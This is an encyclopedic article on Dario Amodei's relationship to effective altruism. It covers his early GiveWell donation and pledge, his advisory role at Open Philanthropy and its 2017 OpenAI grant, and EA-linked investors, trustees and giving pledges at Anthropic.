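# Dario Amodei's relationship to effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

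## Effective altruism, Open Philanthropy and Amodei's early giving

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher who co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021 and has been its chief executive since. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reason to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Amodei does not call himself an effective altruist, but as a graduate student he chose a charity with the help of GiveWell, an evaluator close to the movement, and he later advised the foundation Open Philanthropy on AI. Anthropic's early investors included Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of EA's best-known donors.

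The connection became politically significant in 2026, when Trump administration officials began attacking EA by name. In September, the Department of War posted, "Americanism, not effective altruism." In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) described such attacks as a way for opponents of AI regulation to discredit a much wider public anxiety about the technology.

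### The movement and its organisations

Effective altruism (EA) starts from the observation that some charities achieve far more per dollar than others, and that donors rarely know which. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but does not direct it, defines EA as a philosophy that combines compassion with evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to help. Shultz (2026), who is hostile to EA, quotes that definition in fairness in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. The movement has no leader and no general membership list.

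Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to compare charities. Its staff estimate, where they can, how much each charity spends to prevent a death, and they publish their recommendations.

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 as a community of people who commit to giving more and giving more effectively, according to the EA Forum's entry *Giving What We Can*. Its main tool is a public pledge to give away at least a tenth of one's income. It began with 23 members, according to *Giving What We Can is celebrating our 15th birthday*, and its membership page, *A powerful community of effective givers*, lists 11,476 lifetime pledgers. Giving What We Can and GiveWell were close from early on. University of Oxford (2022) reported that as late as 2014 most members' donations went to global health and development, chiefly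 to charities that GiveWell or Giving What We Can's own researchers had recommended.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. Karnofsky co-founded it and led it for years. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. Because its staff had a fortune to spend and did not need to win over small donors, they could fund work, including AI research, that would never appear in a ranking of lives saved per dollar.

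The reasoning that favoured cheap vaccines also led part of the movement to focus on AI. If advanced AI could kill everyone, all future generations would be lost too, so even a small reduction in the probability might outweigh a large, certain gain elsewhere. Few people were working on the problem, which made an extra dollar or researcher seem even more valuable. The argument's weakness is that nobody can measure this probability the way a health charity can measure vaccination rates.

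Karnofsky was slow to accept the concern about AI risk. People from the circles that later became EA introduced him to it in 2007, and he found it fascinating to discuss. In May 2012 he nevertheless published a detailed critique of the Singularity Institute, then the leading group working on AI risk. The critique became the most upvoted article ever on the forum LessWrong, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a wiki entry about him. Within a few years, however, GiveWell's blog was running posts in Open Philanthropy's name that listed advanced AI and pandemics among the catastrophic risks the foundation meant to reduce. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, grants that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but says that global health and development has received much more money for many years, as quoted in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its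 own story* (2026).

EA grew steadily until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Bankman-Fried, had been the face of the movement. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, traces his link to EA to a 2012 lunch with MacAskill, who became his moral adviser. A US jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and the movement had several difficult years before Robinson said in autumn 2026 that it was "on an up" again. The collapse affects how to interpret anyone's later statements about EA, because it gave technology executives, who previously had little to lose by using the name, a good reason to avoid it whatever they believed.

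### Amodei's donation for 2009

Amodei was born in San Francisco in 1983, studied physics at Stanford and took a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton with a thesis on the collective behaviour of neural circuits. After postdoctoral work at Stanford's medical school, he moved into machine learning in 2014, first at the Chinese company Baidu and then at Google Brain. He joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its vice president of research. His official World Economic Forum biography, *Dario Amodei*, credits him with leading the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with co-inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. In 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and seven of the group founded Anthropic the following year. The founders have since pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, as Fore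 (2026) described in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*.

His interest in GiveWell predates all of these jobs. Daniela Amodei said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that her brother was a very early fan, "I think in 2007 or 2008". Estadão's *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic*, a Portuguese version of a *New York Times* profile from November 2026, describes him as immersed in GiveWell's online forums in 2007. Dario Amodei himself gave the year as 2008. His account deserves the most weight because he wrote it about two years after the event, while the others date from long afterwards.

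That account is a guest post on GiveWell's blog from the start of June 2010. GiveWell (2010) said in its introduction that its staff had held several in-depth conversations with Amodei while he was making his decision. In *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, he described himself as a physics student at Princeton who had been donating to organisations in the developing world since 2006 and had found GiveWell through a link on an economics blog. He also explained why he had given $10,000 through GiveWell's pledge fund in 2009, all of it to VillageReach, a charity that improves the delivery of childhood vaccines.

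GiveWell then recommended twelve charities, six of them in developing-world health. Amodei thought the case was convincing for only two, VillageReach and Stop TB, which funds governments to treat tuberculosis. The two looked similar on cost, with GiveWell estimating about $545 per infant death averted by VillageReach and between $150 and $750 per death averted by Stop TB. But Stop TB mostly treats adults, and Amodei judged an adult's death to be perhaps two or three times as bad as an infant's, because adults have deeper experiences and connections with other people. By his values, this made Stop TB two to three times as cost-effective. He called the judgement subjective and granted that others could reasonably reject it.

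He gave to VillageReach anyway, because he cared most about what he called execution, meaning everything that has to go right for a cost-effectiveness estimate to hold. He expected complicated projects to fail by default, and to fail more often in charity, where recipients have no direct way to tell donors whether the help is working. So he looked for a short chain of steps, each of which someone checks. For a vaccination programme, he asked whether the vaccines reach the clinics and stay effective in transport and storage, whether staff administer them safely, whether the charity has a plan for extra money, and whether anyone measures vaccination rates at the end. VillageReach tracked deliveries by phone, helped to keep the refrigerators powered and compared changes in vaccination rates against controls. The one gap he noted was that nobody systematically confirmed that staff gave the injections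 correctly. Stop TB handed its drugs to governments, which then had to manage all the same logistics as well as diagnosis and repeated treatment, and he could not see enough of that process to trust it.

Amodei finally chose VillageReach because of the signal his donation would send. He saw a donation as a vote on what the charitable sector should become. VillageReach was small enough for money from GiveWell's readers to make a large difference to it, and other charities might notice. He also thought it more urgent to reward careful execution than low cost, because many programmes were probably wasting their money altogether. Logistics also attracted less funding than it deserved because it was dull.

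He hoped the gift would save 20 children, slightly more than the 18 that $10,000 would save at $545 per child. He said he did not much miss the new car he had not bought. He also listed considerations he could not weigh, such as the effect of lower child mortality on population growth, and conceded that any of them might overturn his conclusion.

In the comments, a parent objected to ranking adult lives above infant lives. Karnofsky defended the ranking as a common preference and pointed to research on how people value deaths at different ages. Ord, who had launched Giving What We Can seven months earlier, argued that a child who survives will live through the same adult years and some adolescent ones as well, so counting years of life still favours the child. Karnofsky replied that the surveys measured how people value deaths, not years of life, and that respondents in some of them gave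 the loss of a 20-year-old about four times the weight of the loss of a newborn.

Much of this would be familiar to effective altruists today. Amodei put numbers on lives and stated his moral weights openly enough for strangers to criticize them. But he decided against the charity with the better adjusted figure because he distrusted long chains of assumptions. That caution is in tension with the later EA case for work on AI risk, which depends on a longer chain of assumptions than the case for Stop TB. The post doesn't use the phrase "effective altruism" or mention AI.

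### What the pledge committed him to

Amodei also signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Effective altruists say he was the 43rd person to sign it. If that is right, he joined after the 23 founding members of November 2009, who included the philosopher Peter Singer and the development economist Michael Kremer, and well before membership reached 264 in 2012. Giving What We Can publishes a numbered list of its members with the dates they joined.

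The pledge was narrower then than it is now. Under the wording on the site in July 2011, signers promised to give at least ten percent of their earnings, from that day until retirement, to whichever organisations could best use the money to fight poverty in developing countries. Early signers therefore made no commitment concerning AI. During 2014 the organisation widened the aim to helping people in those countries "now and in the years to come", and around the end of that year to improving the lives of others anywhere. The last change opened the pledge to donors who cared most about animals or the long-term future, but it was controversial because some members feared it would dilute what the group stood for.

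The pledge was also not legally binding. Giving What We Can recommends charities, but members can choose their own, as the University of Oxford noted. Signers did not have to support the movement's other causes or use its name, which hardly existed at the time; the Centre for Effective Altruism dates from 2011. Amodei's signature is good evidence that he then accepted a demanding view of what well-off people owe to poor people, but it does not show whether he has given a tenth of his income every year since.

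People who argue about Amodei and EA often confuse three things that require different evidence. Self-identification depends on whether he calls himself an effective altruist. Documented ties are recorded facts, such as a donation, a signature, an advisory post or an investment. Influence is the causal claim that EA ideas changed what he thinks or does, and it can be true of someone who has never joined anything. The journalist Ezra Klein, for example, said at the start of a 2021 interview with Karnofsky that the movement had greatly influenced him (The New York Times, *Transcript*, 2021), but that does not make him a member.

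Torres writes that Amodei "was among the very first EAs". This is close to accurate about his ties, since few people made a GiveWell donation in 2009 and were also among the first fifty pledgers, but as a claim about his identity it applies a label that was not yet in use. Shultz goes further and sorts Anthropic's newly rich employees into open effective altruists, those "hiding in plain sight" and the merely curious, so that denying being an effective altruist can count as concealing it.

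EA's influence on Amodei is the hardest part of the relationship to establish, and the order of events matters. Friends and colleagues told the *New York Times* that EA was central to his outlook, along with rationalism, a neighbouring movement that tries to apply dispassionate reasoning to the world and whose best-known writers warn of AI catastrophe. But in Estadão's version of the same profile, a school friend, Colin Heckman, recalled that Amodei was already obsessed with AI in 2007, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and was saying that people had to build it the right way or humanity was finished. He was also reading blogs such as Overcoming Bias, where writers discussed whether AI might exterminate humanity.

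Heckman's memory is almost twenty years old, but if it is accurate, Amodei was worried about AI before he first donated through GiveWell and five years before Karnofsky published his critique of the Singularity Institute. GiveWell clearly shaped how he gave to charity. His fear of AI seems to have come from Kurzweil and the rationalist blogs. However, rationalism and EA drew on many of the same people, and a Princeton student reading both in 2008 would have had little reason to treat them as separate.

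## Advice to Open Philanthropy and the 2017 grant to OpenAI

Amodei and Holden Karnofsky stayed in touch after Amodei's guest post on GiveWell's blog, and became housemates in San Francisco after GiveWell moved there in 2013. Karnofsky was then trying to work out how a large donor could speed up biology and medicine. He did this work under the name GiveWell Labs, which became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. He knew little biology, and Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's medical school, taught him some.

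### From biology tutor to AI advisor

In GiveWell's *Exploring life sciences funding* (2014), Karnofsky called Amodei the most helpful person in this effort. Amodei recommended readings and made introductions. Karnofsky read seven chapters of a cell biology textbook and questioned Amodei about them at length, and the two discussed the abstracts of grant proposals and *Nature* papers. Amodei also helped pick further advisors. He and his network judged the candidates' science, and Karnofsky judged their fit with GiveWell.

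Karnofsky deliberately chose someone close to him. He argued that a funder often does not know which questions to ask early in an investigation, and so needs long, friendly and repeated conversations with an expert who will tolerate basic ones. This is a sensible way to learn a subject, but it means that the funder's first impressions of a field come from friends. In March 2014, Karen Wager-Smith, a reader who had spent years in life science research, warned in the comments that Amodei would unwittingly steer GiveWell towards work that benefits scientists like him instead of patients. Karnofsky replied that he was looking seriously at both sides of that debate.

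The role was paid, at least at first. In a footnote to the January 2014 post, Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell had recently started paying Amodei for work on its priorities, with money that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had set aside for outside researchers. He did not say how much. In its main publications on AI from 2015 to 2017, Open Philanthropy named Amodei as an advisor but did not say whether it still paid him or how long the role would last.

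He began advising on AI almost as early. In 2013 Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, met the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, to discuss its strategy. By 2015, when Amodei was at Baidu, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described him and Steinhardt as "our main advisors on the topic at this time". Open Philanthropy also helped fund a grant programme on AI risk run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Amodei joined the panel that reviewed the applications.

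The foundation first called these people scientific advisors and later technical advisors. In September 2016, MIRI (2016) listed four of them: Amodei, who had just moved to OpenAI; Steinhardt at Stanford; Chris Olah at Google Brain; and Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley. Christiano had also joined OpenAI within six months.

### What Open Philanthropy took from the advice

The foundation's staff credited Amodei by name for some suggestions in the 2015 report. He argued that AI able to run a country's military planning could unsettle relations between nuclear powers, and that this might be among the technology's most serious and least studied dangers. He also approved a paragraph saying that misuse of this kind could matter as much as humans losing control of AI. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the groups most active on AI risk, had concentrated on loss of control, so Amodei raised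 a concern with the foundation that its usual contacts in the movement had not.

Amodei's influence on Open Philanthropy's forecasts was larger but is harder to isolate. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within 20 years. By this he meant AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He wrote that he would not have given AI such a high priority without this belief. He found surveys of researchers and trends in computing power unreliable, and put more weight on long discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, whom he described as "close friends I've met through GiveWell and effective altruism".

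The three advisors listed the core problems that AI researchers had yet to solve, meaning kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. Three other early-career researchers then helped refine the list. The problems seemed fairly few, and many looked as though they might have overlapping solutions or be solved by further improvements in deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress. Transformative AI would have looked remote if the list had been very long or if each problem had needed its own breakthrough. Taken together, the group's estimates put the probability at 10% or more. Karnofsky said he could have settled on a much lower figure if these advisors had reached different conclusions.

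Karnofsky acknowledged that his advisors were junior and unrepresentative and that his conversations with them were undocumented, and he did not expect to convince outsiders. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post that shares its main title with the earlier report, he also listed the risk of an "echo chamber" formed by his closest advisors and the EA community. As a check, his team approached 35 AI researchers outside their circle and spoke to 25. They looked especially for sceptics but met fewer strong ones than they had expected. A few prominent researchers whom they suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, so the check was weakest among the people it most needed to reach. If anything, progress since 2016 makes the forecast look cautious, though this does not show that the process behind it was broad enough.

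The advisors also shaped ideas about which research deserved funding. In June 2016 all four, with two co-authors, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on practical difficulties such as stopping a system from gaming the reward it is trained to maximise. MIRI reported that Open Philanthropy soon said it wanted to fund related work, so the advisors had written the agenda that the foundation hoped to fund. They thought less of MIRI's own, more mathematical approach. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) reported their view that it had limited potential compared with other directions. Despite this, the foundation gave MIRI $500,000, and in 2017 it gave a further $3.75 million over three years.

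Whether Amodei gave this advice as an effective altruist is a separate question. In September 2016, Karnofsky called himself part of the EA community. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he described one housemate, Nick Beckstead, as well connected in the movement. He wrote that his other housemates, like him, tended to be sympathetic to its goals but "not tightly integrated into the community". He did not name them, but Amodei was living with him in early 2014 and again in March 2017, so the description probably includes Amodei. It is useful because Karnofsky was a friend writing years before anyone had a political reason to emphasize or downplay the connection.

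### The $30 million grant

Amodei said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* that he joined OpenAI around July 2016. OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than a year old. Its staff approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with its own proposal. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant, paid at $10 million a year for three years. The total was sixty times what it had given MIRI the year before. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work.

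In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and for careful study of future policy problems.

The foundation's staff wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on anything the money would pay for. They wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and government that employed top researchers and were openly trying to build transformative AI. They thought such laboratories would help decide whether safety research became a respectable career, and would have a say in policy if the technology came soon. They had originally disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because they thought some breakthroughs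 might need to be kept secure. By 2017 OpenAI had published statements closer to their own view, and they knew of no clear remaining disagreement.

Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers and said that it could not fully explain the amount. One reason it gave was that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

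The announcement ended with a disclosure that Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Earlier in the announcement, the staff had counted "informal relationships" between the two organisations as an advantage because they would make communication easier.

The advisors' opinions influenced the staff's reasoning in two places. They judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the best candidates for a partnership, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and two of the four advisors listed the previous autumn now worked at OpenAI. The argument about size also relied on Karnofsky's estimate, made with Amodei's help, of the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The staff said they had also discussed the grant with technical advisors, but did not name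 them. Amodei may not have taken part in those discussions.

### Objections to the grant

Some effective altruists complained that the arrangement looked improper, whatever the merits of the grant. Open Philanthropy did not describe any steps to keep Amodei, Christiano or Karnofsky out of the decision. These critics argued that when a funder tolerates even the appearance of favouritism, it damages trust in the whole movement and makes it harder for people to get serious concerns heard.

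Other critics compared the grant with the one to MIRI. Their complaint is more damaging because it concerns how the foundation worked, not only how it looked. Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's best papers before granting it $500,000, with advisors whose backgrounds inclined them towards a rival approach. It reported no similar review by likely sceptics before granting OpenAI $30 million. Staff did talk to safety organisations and other AI laboratories beforehand, which is some safeguard, but they did not publish what they were told.

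In the foundation's defence, it published the ties on the same page as the grant, and critics have quoted that page ever since. The field was also tiny in 2017, so almost anyone able to judge OpenAI's research would have known people who worked there. A rule against consulting friends would have left Karnofsky with less informed advice. OpenAI had no shareholders who could profit from the grant, although its researchers stood to gain from a better-funded employer.

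Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationships, so nobody can fairly accuse it of hiding them, and some readers discounted its judgement because of them. But the disclosure does not show whether the relationships influenced the decision. Outsiders still cannot tell whether Amodei recommended his own employer, or whether the unnamed staff member who investigated the grant felt free to oppose it when the foundation's executive director was going to join OpenAI's board. A statement that the advisors at OpenAI had recused themselves would have removed much of the doubt.

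A different objection has since become more prominent, which is that the grant helped a laboratory that worked mainly on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2017 that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. Over the next three years, Amodei led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and critics in the AI safety community argue that these models set off the race that people worried about AI had wanted to avoid.

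The money alone probably did not change much. According to Karnofsky, OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion by 2016, and $30 million is 3% of that. The grant may have been a larger share of OpenAI's actual budget, since committed money is not always available to spend, but OpenAI was well connected and could have looked for funding elsewhere. The value to OpenAI of having the best-known funder of AI safety work on its board is much harder to estimate.

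Defenders answer that the grant bought the foundation a say in OpenAI's governance at a formative time. In 2017 the foundation's staff set a fair test of this, which was whether the partnership would lead to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Even people sympathetic to the grant concede that a single director's effect is hard to demonstrate. The claim of influence therefore remains plausible but unproven, as does the claim that the grant sped up AI.

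The grant came up again in September 2026, when Trump officials attacked effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, cites it as an example of EA-linked spending on AI safety. In the same article, David Sacks, a Trump adviser, places EA-linked organisations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for regulation and could handicap the United States. The grant does not fit that description well, because it was an unrestricted gift to an American company that was trying to build AI.

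### Karnofsky's move to Anthropic

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and their colleagues founded Anthropic. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to an editor's note on his *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (2014), and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Anthropic did not announce the hire. Mathews and Goldman (2025) first reported it a month later in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, after Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile.

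His title is member of technical staff, and when he was hired he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models. The podcast Clearer Thinking describes his job as designing that policy and otherwise preparing for highly advanced AI.

Karnofsky, who ran the foundation that Amodei once advised, now works for the company that Amodei runs. Nine months passed between Karnofsky's two jobs, so he was not running a grantmaker while on Anthropic's payroll. A conflict of interest remains within the company because he helps write the rules that are supposed to restrain its president, who is his wife, and its chief executive, who is his brother-in-law. He reported to Kaplan rather than directly to either of them, but Kaplan co-founded Anthropic with them.

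## EA-linked investors, trustees and pledges at Anthropic

People with ties to effective altruism supplied most of Anthropic's early money, years before Karnofsky took a job there. They also held the first seats on the trust that helps choose its board. Since the company listed its shares in November 2026, critics have looked at the money going from Anthropic's founders and staff to EA groups.

### The first two funding rounds

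On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, the first large round of outside investment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and for years one of the main private funders of work on AI risk, led the round. The other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, an EA-linked funder now called Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum. Anthropic did not publish how much each invested.

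Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in Anthropic in his own name. The announcement does not mention Open Philanthropy, and the foundation has no known grants to Anthropic, though it gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Unlike a foundation's grant, which buys no shares, a personal investment makes the investor richer if the company succeeds. Moskovitz has since reportedly moved his shares into a nonprofit vehicle. If so, he would no longer profit personally, but the money available for his philanthropy would still depend on Anthropic's value.

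The second round was almost five times as large as the first. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates the announcement to 29 April 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried led this Series B. Anthropic also listed as investors Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two executives at his companies who shared his interest in effective altruism. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, but Anthropic did not list Moskovitz.

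About $500 million of the $580 million came from FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research. This EA-linked money was roughly 70% of everything Anthropic had raised in its two rounds. The company had about 40 employees and no product on sale, and it needed the money for computing power.

### What became of the FTX stake

Bankman-Fried was the largest early investor, but his investment gave him little formal power. Amodei has said he saw enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. FTX went bankrupt about six months after the investment was announced.

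The bankruptcy administrators took over the shares, by then roughly 8% of Anthropic, and sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. They sold about two thirds in March for $884 million. The largest buyer was an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi. They sold the rest a few months later for about $450 million. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from a marketplace for private-company shares, gives $884 million as the price of the whole stake, but that figure covers only the March sale.

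The proceeds went to FTX's bankruptcy estate to repay customers and other creditors, not to Bankman-Fried or the EA causes he had promised to support. The sale ended the largest EA-linked shareholding in Anthropic outside the company, two and a half years before the listing made such a holding very valuable.

### How the EA-linked share shrank

From 2023, when Google and Amazon invested, Anthropic raised more money than the movement's donors could match. Augment puts Amazon's total commitments at up to $33 billion, about 47 times Anthropic's first two rounds combined. In September 2025 Anthropic announced a further $13 billion from a group led by the investment firm ICONIQ that included Fidelity, BlackRock and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund (Anthropic, 2025). Lichtenberg (2026) reports that another round in spring 2026 raised $45.7 billion.

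In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the total Anthropic has raised at $141 billion. The first two rounds raised $704 million, about 0.5% of that total, and not all of it was EA-linked.

The comparison understates what the early investors got, because they bought when the shares were cheap. FTX's $500 million is about a third of one percent of the $141 billion, but it bought a stake that was still 8% of the company in 2024. Tallinn's and Moskovitz's holdings could also be far larger than their cash contributions suggest. Still, Amazon and Google had become much more important to Anthropic's survival than any effective altruist donor, and by 2026 the largest EA-linked fortunes at the company belonged to people who worked there.

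### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who can dismiss its chief executive. Anthropic gave part of the power to elect directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that some directors should answer to someone other than investors because AI could do great harm or good to people who are neither customers nor investors. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. The number of directors they could elect grew in stages to a majority of the board.

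Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, and all of them had EA links of some kind:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative and had been a managing director of GiveWell.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a health charity that GiveWell had recommended.
- Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, then the legal home of several EA organisations.
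- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, had advised Open Philanthropy alongside Amodei.
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, had earlier founded a research centre at Georgetown University with a large Open Philanthropy grant.

By early 2025 Matheny and Christiano had left the Trust, leaving Shah, Bahl and Robinson, who by then headed the Centre for Effective Altruism. EA-linked people therefore held every filled seat from the Trust's start in 2023 until at least May 2025, and an outsider could reasonably have concluded that the movement had influence over Anthropic's governance.

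Their choices of director don't fit that picture well. The Trust's first director was Jay Kreps, a software executive. In May 2025 these three trustees added Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the directors the Trust had elected by October 2026: Hastings, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, and Chris Liddell, a former deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. None of them is known as an effective altruist.

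Shah was the only one of the Trust's original trustees left when Anthropic filed for its share offering on 26 October 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The other three trustees at that point were Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Fontaine's think tank has received Open Philanthropy money for work on AI, so two of the four trustees are EA-linked if he is counted and one if he is not.

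The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, had left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). His move raises a more concrete question about the trustees' independence than their ties to EA do, because a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to please its managers. Trustees also choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of Fontaine's appointment.

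The Trust's board majority is also less secure than it sounds. The Trust has four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant in October 2026, which left three Trust directors and three others. loops notes that the chief executive breaks ties, so Amodei had the deciding vote until the trustees filled the seat. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but the agreement that presumably sets out how is not public.

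The listing gave the founders more control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. The seven co-founders own the company that holds this share. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, which he thinks looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, the founders' views matter more to Anthropic's direction than the trustees' connections.

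### The pledge to give away 80%

Co-founder Jared Kaplan traces the founders' interest in giving to a car journey he took with Amodei when both were doctoral students. They were on their way to a fellowship event and spent the ride discussing how to investigate which charitable causes do the most good. Kaplan told the story in April 2025 and joked that they had had "so much largesse" to hand out, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

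All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80%, but published accounts disagree about whether that means 80% of their Anthropic equity or of all their wealth. Pollard and Lichtenberg describe a pledge of equity. *Effective Altruism’s big payday* (Stock, 2026) cites an essay Amodei published in January 2026 and describes a pledge of personal wealth. Amodei's own wording deserves more weight than a later paraphrase, and it is the broader promise, because it would also cover cash, houses and the proceeds of shares already sold. The difference is small for now because nearly all the founders' wealth is Anthropic stock, but it could grow as they sell shares and invest the money elsewhere.

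The pledge appears to be a public promise, not a contract. Accounts of it mention no deadline, no recipients and nobody with the power to enforce it, so a founder could change his mind or give the money only in his will. But Lichtenberg reports that Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the listing price, into donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity from which donors can recommend grants but cannot take the money back. Amodei still votes the shares under proxy agreements, and such funds generally face no deadline for giving the money to working charities.

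Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. It raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Amodei's stake, not counting the donor-advised funds, was 240,637,980 shares. The arithmetic is as follows:

- 240,637,980 shares × $83 = about $20.0 billion, which agrees with the estimate in CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026).
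- 80% of $20.0 billion = about $16.0 billion.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the foundation, which Amodei used to advise, directed just over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history. Amodei's 80% would pay for up to sixteen years of grants at that rate. If he put it into a foundation that spent 5% a year, roughly the minimum that American law requires of private foundations, the annual total would be about $800 million, not much less than Coefficient Giving's in 2025. Pollard gives a figure of $112 billion for all seven founders.

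These sums depend on the share price. At the first day's close of $97.17, Amodei's 80% was worth about $18.7 billion. By 24 November the price had fallen to $81.91, reducing that value to about $15.8 billion, a drop nearly three times what Coefficient Giving directed in a year. The stake also includes about 2.2 million stock options, under 1% of the total, which he must pay to exercise. He has turned much less into cash. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

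Giving their shares away will not reduce the founders' control of the company, because their voting power comes from the Class F share. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of his stock and keep his say over how that share is voted. Amodei would therefore keep almost all of his authority after giving away most of his fortune under the pledge.

People often confuse the founders' pledge with employees' share donations and the company's Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic encourages its employees to donate shares. Stock repeats a former employee's recollection that an interviewer asked whether he would commit two thirds of his equity to charity, and that he was unsure whether the job depended on his answer. The company has also put 5% of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund, which will give to charities and may support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their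 jobs. The fund, which belongs to neither Amodei nor the EA movement, held about $70 billion at $83 a share.

### Does the money compromise EA groups?

Critics on several sides think effective altruism is closely tied to AI companies. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its stock market listing to send billions of dollars to the movement. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead.

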